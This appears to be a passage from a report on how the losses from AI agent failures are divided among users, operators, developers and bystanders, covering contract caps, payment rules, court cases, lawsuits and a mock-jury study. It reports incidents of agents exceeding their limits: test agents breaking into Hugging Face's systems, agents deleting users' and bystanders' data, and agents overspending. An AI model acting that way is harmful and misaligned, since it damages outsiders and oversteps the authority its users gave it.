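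Bystanders' losses are probably the hardest of these to measure, and whether a precaution is worth its cost can depend on them. If bystanders in the example lost $250,000 instead of $600,000, the same care would prevent only $27,000 of losses a year, and a rule that made the operator pay for it would waste $3,000.

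## Contracts, courts and regulators: who ends up paying

Who pays first after an agent failure usually depends on the contracts that the user, operator and developer agreed to in advance. Bystanders have no such contract, so they depend on the general law or on a regulator. Either way, whoever first suffered the loss still bears a large part of it in many cases.

### What providers' terms leave with users

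Under OpenAI's US terms of use in force in 2025, the company's total liability to a user could not exceed $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. Anthropic's consumer terms of that year used the same $100 but counted only six months of payments. At typical subscription prices, the caps come to:

| Monthly price | Most that OpenAI would owe | Most that Anthropic would owe |
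|---|---|---|
| Free | $100 | $100 |
| $20 | $240 | $120 |
| $200 | $2,400 | $1,200 |

Suppose an agent deletes a freelance designer's files and she loses $50,000. On OpenAI's $20 plan, she would bear at least $49,760 of the loss, even if OpenAI was plainly at fault. She might bear all of it, because the terms also excluded indirect losses such as lost profits and lost data.

Contracts between businesses commonly cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. If an operator pays a developer $60,000 a year and a flaw in the model costs the operator $1m, the operator can recover at most $60,000 from the developer. Some terms also shift outsiders' losses to the user. OpenAI's terms required organisations to indemnify it, or cover its costs, if an outsider sued over their use of the service. If a stranger sued OpenAI over a small firm's agent, the small firm could end up paying.

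Courts don't enforce every such limit. In 2025, the California Supreme Court held in New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products that a contract can't cap damages for wilful injury. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader whose digital content damages a consumer's other files must repair the damage or pay compensation if reasonable care would have prevented it. Neither rule would help the designer, since nobody meant to delete her files and she was using the agent for business.

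Companies sometimes pay more than they owe. Replit promised Lemkin a refund after his complaint became public, though it may well have owed him nothing under its terms. The written terms are probably a better guide than his refund to what a little-known user can expect.

### When an agent buys the wrong thing

US rules on card payments date from the 1970s and depend on whether the cardholder authorised the payment. For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Someone who gives an agent a card and asks it to buy shoes has probably authorised the purchase, even if the agent picks the wrong pair.

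Regulation E, the rule for debit cards, is stricter on the customer. If a customer gives someone else the means of payment, any payments that person then makes count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Both rules refer to a "person", and it is unclear how they apply to software. The most natural reading is that the user made the payment with a tool, which leaves the user equally exposed to the loss.

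Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or were not as agreed. This doesn't help if the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered. For a credit card in the United States, the likely results are:

| What went wrong | Who probably ends up paying |
|---|---|
| The shop sends the wrong item | The shop |
| The agent orders the wrong item | The user, unless the shop accepts returns |
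| The agent exceeds the user's spending limit | Usually the user, since the bank and shop could not see the limit |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent pay a criminal | Unclear; the bank or shop if the payment counts as unauthorised |
| A thief steals the card number and uses it | The bank or shop, apart from up to $50 |

European shoppers have better protection, mostly because of general consumer law. Consumers in the EU and Britain can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This right would apply if an agent bought the wrong jacket, but not if it bought perishable food, like the dozen eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought, or booked a hotel room for fixed dates.

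The price of a mistaken purchase is also a poor measure of the loss. Suppose a user returns $400 shoes for a full refund and pays $15 in postage, while the shop spends $25 on inspecting and repacking them. The loss is $40 plus some time, and the shop bears more than half of the $40, although it only filled an order. If the agent books a nonrefundable $400 flight, the user loses $400, but much of that is a transfer to the airline, which keeps the money and may resell the seat.

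In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced systems that give agents their own payment credentials, on which users can set limits. Such credentials could block some overspending and make the rest easier to prove. Banks, shops and operators would still have to agree on who pays for overspending that isn't blocked.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts have dealt with company chatbots for longer than with agents. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Air Canada argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", and the British Columbia tribunal rejected it in February 2024.

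The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages returned part of a fare that Air Canada had already collected, so the airline had gained what he lost. The hours he spent on the case were a further loss, with no matching gain for the airline, and the award did not cover them.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But an operator that can't deny responsibility for what its software tells a customer will find it harder to deny responsibility when the software buys or deletes something using power the operator gave it.

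An outsider had less success in Georgia, where the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and Walters could not show that it had harmed him. The ruling seems fair on the facts, but bystanders often have no receipt, no copy of the chatbot's answer and no contract with the company, all of which Moffatt had.

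In the same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her son had used before his suicide. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so the size of the payment is not public.

### The suits over OpenAI's agents

On 29 September 2026, within three months of the break-in at Hugging Face, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over it in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. The suit also relies on a state law in force since January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Under that law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is roughly the argument that failed for Air Canada. OpenAI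 calls the suit "completely without merit".

The new law removes only that one defence. The nonprofit must still prove its case, including that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or knowingly caused the access. OpenAI could plausibly reply that it didn't know, since it reported learning of the intrusion only afterwards. The nonprofit argues that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue.

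Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the nonprofit suing OpenAI is mainly asking for an order against further break-ins. The computer crime law also lets the owner of a hacked system claim compensation, including the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. That would cover much of Hugging Face's forensic work, but the nonprofit doesn't own the hacked system. It could therefore win its case without OpenAI having to pay for any of Hugging Face's loss.

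California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading people about its safeguards and created a public nuisance by running tests that endanger anyone with a computer on the internet. It wants the court to restore money that people and organisations lost and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

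The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is the position of bystanders such as RubyGems' maintainers, who neither chose the risk nor shared in whatever OpenAI gained from the tests.

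OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, an independent report and stronger safeguards, and said that OpenAI would continue to work with Bonta's office. Other labs have reported similar incidents, which may be a reason to sue them too, but that doesn't reimburse the organisations that paid for repairs.

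### Why penalties don't measure losses

If California wins, each remedy would enter a cost account in a different place:

| Remedy | What happens to the money | Place in the cost account |
|---|---|---|
| An order to change the tests | OpenAI spends it on safeguards | Defence cost |
| Restoration | OpenAI returns it to those who lost it | Transfer to victims |
| Disgorgement (giving up profits) | OpenAI surrenders what it gained | Transfer, based on the gain from skipped safeguards |
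| Civil penalties | OpenAI pays the state and the county | Transfer to government |

When California's attorney general wins penalties for unfair competition, the state and the county where the court sits split the money. Hugging Face, RubyGems and the wiki's moderator get none of it unless the government decides to help them.

The size of a penalty also has little to do with the damage. It depends on how the court counts violations. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and took about 17,600 actions, according to EconoTimes. At $2,500 each for one defendant:

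| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole attack | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each agent | 700 | $1.75m |
| Each action | 17,600 | $44m |

Hugging Face's loss is the same in all three rows. A California court must also consider how serious and deliberate the misconduct was and the defendant's wealth, so a rich company may pay more than a poor one for the same harm. A researcher who entered a $44m penalty as the cost of the break-in would be recording a legal decision about OpenAI rather than Hugging Face's loss.

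Restoration may not cover most of these losses, because under California's unfair competition law it is generally limited to money or property that the defendant acquired from the victims. OpenAI didn't acquire the hours Hugging Face's staff spent rebuilding machines, or the minutes users spent changing their tokens. Customers who paid OpenAI after relying on its safety promises might have a stronger claim to restoration than the organisations that its agents attacked.

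Other states have asked for less. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a letter in which 15 states tell OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing and stop the tests until it can show they are safe. The listed demands don't include compensation for victims. The records could still help victims, who would need them to prove what the agents did.

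*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Companies have good legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects to pay. But it does suggest that today's division of losses may not last.

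### When a bystander loses only money

In many countries, a careless person must pay for injuries and damaged property but usually not for purely financial losses to strangers. In the English case Spartan Steel v. Martin (1973), a contractor cut a power cable and stopped a nearby factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal ruined in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It got nothing for the £1,767 of profit it would have made on four more batches before the power came back, because that loss did not follow from any physical damage.

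California has a similar rule. During a gas leak near Los Angeles that began in 2015 and lasted for months, thousands of residents moved out and local shops lost customers. The state's Supreme Court held in 2019 that businesses without injury or property damage could not recover the lost income by suing the gas company for negligence.

Judges worry that without the rule limiting negligence claims for purely financial loss, a single careless act could create unlimited claims. An agent that stops a payment system for an hour might cost a million strangers a little money each, and some of them would have customers who could lose money too. The worry is reasonable, but the rule leaves losses with people who did nothing wrong. It matters for agents because they mostly damage records and schedules, and whether deleted data counts as damaged property is disputed.

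Some courts make an exception by allowing claims for careless false statements, which is how Moffatt won, and statutes such as California's computer crime law can create a right to compensation. French law also allows compensation for purely financial losses more readily. A bystander could therefore be compensated in France but not in England for the same agent failure.

Bystanders can often claim from somebody they do have a contract with. A renter whose car booking disappeared can ask the rental business for a refund, and the business can ask its software supplier. But each contract on the way up may have a cap. Suppose 500 renters each recover $60 of losses from one rental business:

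| Party | Pays | Recovers | Left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental business | $30,000 | $6,000 from the software firm (one year's fees) | $24,000 |
| Software firm | $6,000 | $2,400 from the agent's operator (one year's fees) | $3,600 |
| Agent's operator | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 |

The rental business ends up bearing 80% of the loss, although it never used the agent. A record of the operator's payments would show $2,400. If the renters don't claim, they bear the whole loss and nobody makes these payments.

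### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier to claim for some harms. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that the maker was careless. The victim doesn't have to be a customer, and the maker can't use its terms of service to exclude liability.

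The directive protects only natural persons, which excludes companies, and only against certain kinds of damage:

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A stranger suffers an injury | Yes |
| A family's photographs disappear for good | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| The family has a free backup and restores them | Probably not, since there may be no financial loss |
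| A car-rental company loses its bookings | No |
| A patient wastes a morning on a cancelled appointment | No, if time or money is the only loss |
| Somebody's medical record leaks | Not by itself, though data protection law may give a claim |

The directive excludes property only if it is used exclusively for work, so a self-employed person's laptop can qualify if they also use it privately. The wording for data is narrower and covers only data that the victim does not use for professional purposes. If an agent ruined both the laptop and a customer list on it, the owner could probably claim for the laptop but not the list, even if the list was worth more.

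Victims would otherwise find it very hard to prove their case, because the maker usually has the records. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them, so the victim doesn't have to work out how the operator and developer should share the cost.

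The directive should significantly help consumers who lose personal files. It would have done little for the victims of the PocketOS deletion, who mostly suffered lost business data, lost working time and delays. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, so these victims still depend on contracts and national law.

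### How mock jurors divide the fault

US victims more often have to prove fault, and a jury may have to divide that fault by percentage. An AI system can't be a defendant, but jurors may blame it anyway. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to that blame.

The researchers recruited 199 American adults online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant read two of four invented cases with a $100,000 loss and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI system itself. The researchers then told participants that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In a third round, participants learned some of the rules that turn fault into money and could change their answers.

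In one case that closely resembles the failures described earlier, the owner of an electronics shop shares a web server with his neighbour, who runs a restaurant. The neighbour asks an AI system to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server also holds the shop's data. The AI finds the server full, assumes that old orders no longer matter and deletes them. The shop owner can't process orders and repair claims for months, which costs him $100,000. He is a bystander to the AI, but he is partly to blame because he managed the server, left the files without clear labels and ignored two emails recommending a free backup.

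Just over a third of participants (36%) assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one case. When they had to reassign that share, they often did not give all of it to the company. The victim's or user's share rose in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%).

Some of that increase is only arithmetic. Three participants began with the same division in a case about a leaked book manuscript, and ended with different ones:

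| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant who gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant who scaled everyone up | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant who moved fault away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Scaling everyone up is reasonable, and US courts often use the same method when one party can't pay. If scaling up isn't counted as shifting blame, the proportion falls from 73% to 27%. The lower figure is probably the better measure of real shifts towards victims and users, though some of those may come from people who changed their minds on a second reading.

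In the deleted-data case, participants gave the shop owner an average of 41.2% of the fault once the AI was excluded. Most US states reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault, which would leave him at most $58,800. Many states also bar compensation entirely when the victim's share is above a certain level. In one group of 51 participants, 17 gave him between 50% and 70% of the fault, so he would receive nothing in a state that bars compensation for victims with at least half the fault.

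These numbers don't show what typically happens to a bystander. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the case so that the owner would bear about half of the fault, while the renters in the PocketOS case had ignored no warnings. Participants also decided alone, without lawyers or other jurors to argue with. The experiment is better evidence that blaming the machine can cost someone else money than it is of the amount.

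How much a victim receives can depend more on the legal rule than on the jury. Suppose the victim is 10% at fault, the company 20% and the user 70%, and the user has no money:

| Rule | Victim receives from a $100,000 loss |
|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $20,000 |
| Any defendant at fault can be made to pay for all (joint and several liability) | $90,000 |
| A victim with any fault gets nothing | $0 |

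Nguyen and colleagues propose the second rule for careless companies and users of generative AI. It would protect victims from users who can't pay, although a company with 20% of the fault may reasonably object to paying 90% of the loss. The rule would not help when the AI's share shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments. Jurors seem unlikely to abuse the rule. Participants who were told about a rule with a sharp threshold crossed that threshold in 3.9% of judgments, compared with 2.3% for those who were not told.

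Another approach is to treat an agent like an employee and assign its whole share of the fault to the company that deployed it. In Spencer v. Johnson, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and because the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, the employer was liable for the whole award. This approach would stop the AI's share from shifting to the victim, but jurors could still overestimate the victim's own share.

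### Losses that nobody sues over

A loss appears in court records only if somebody knows who caused it, can prove it and expects to recover more than the case costs. Moffatt could sue over C$650.88 because the tribunal charged him C$125 and he didn't need a lawyer. A claim that costs $5,000 to bring and has a 50% chance of success makes financial sense only if the loss is above $10,000, unless the winner also recovers the costs.

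Liability caps discourage many users with larger losses from suing. The designer who lost $50,000 has no reason to spend $5,000 on a lawsuit that can return at most $240. OpenAI's US terms also send most disputes to private arbitration, which rarely produces a public record. The lack of a court judgment is therefore poor evidence that a user lost little.

Bystanders have not signed contracts that cap damages or require arbitration, but they are less likely than users to know that an agent was involved, and the rule limiting recovery for purely financial losses defeats many of their claims. A class action can combine small claims, though a lawyer will want a defendant who can pay and a legal theory that covers every claimant. Regulators can act without a private lawsuit, but they tend to pursue well-known companies and alarming incidents.

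Timing also distorts the court record. The suits against OpenAI may take years, and a settlement could end them without a finding on who lost what. Suppose that in one year, one agent injures a pedestrian who wins $20,000, and another wastes $30 worth of time for each of 1,000 strangers. The strangers lost $30,000 in total, but the court records would include only the pedestrian's $20,000.
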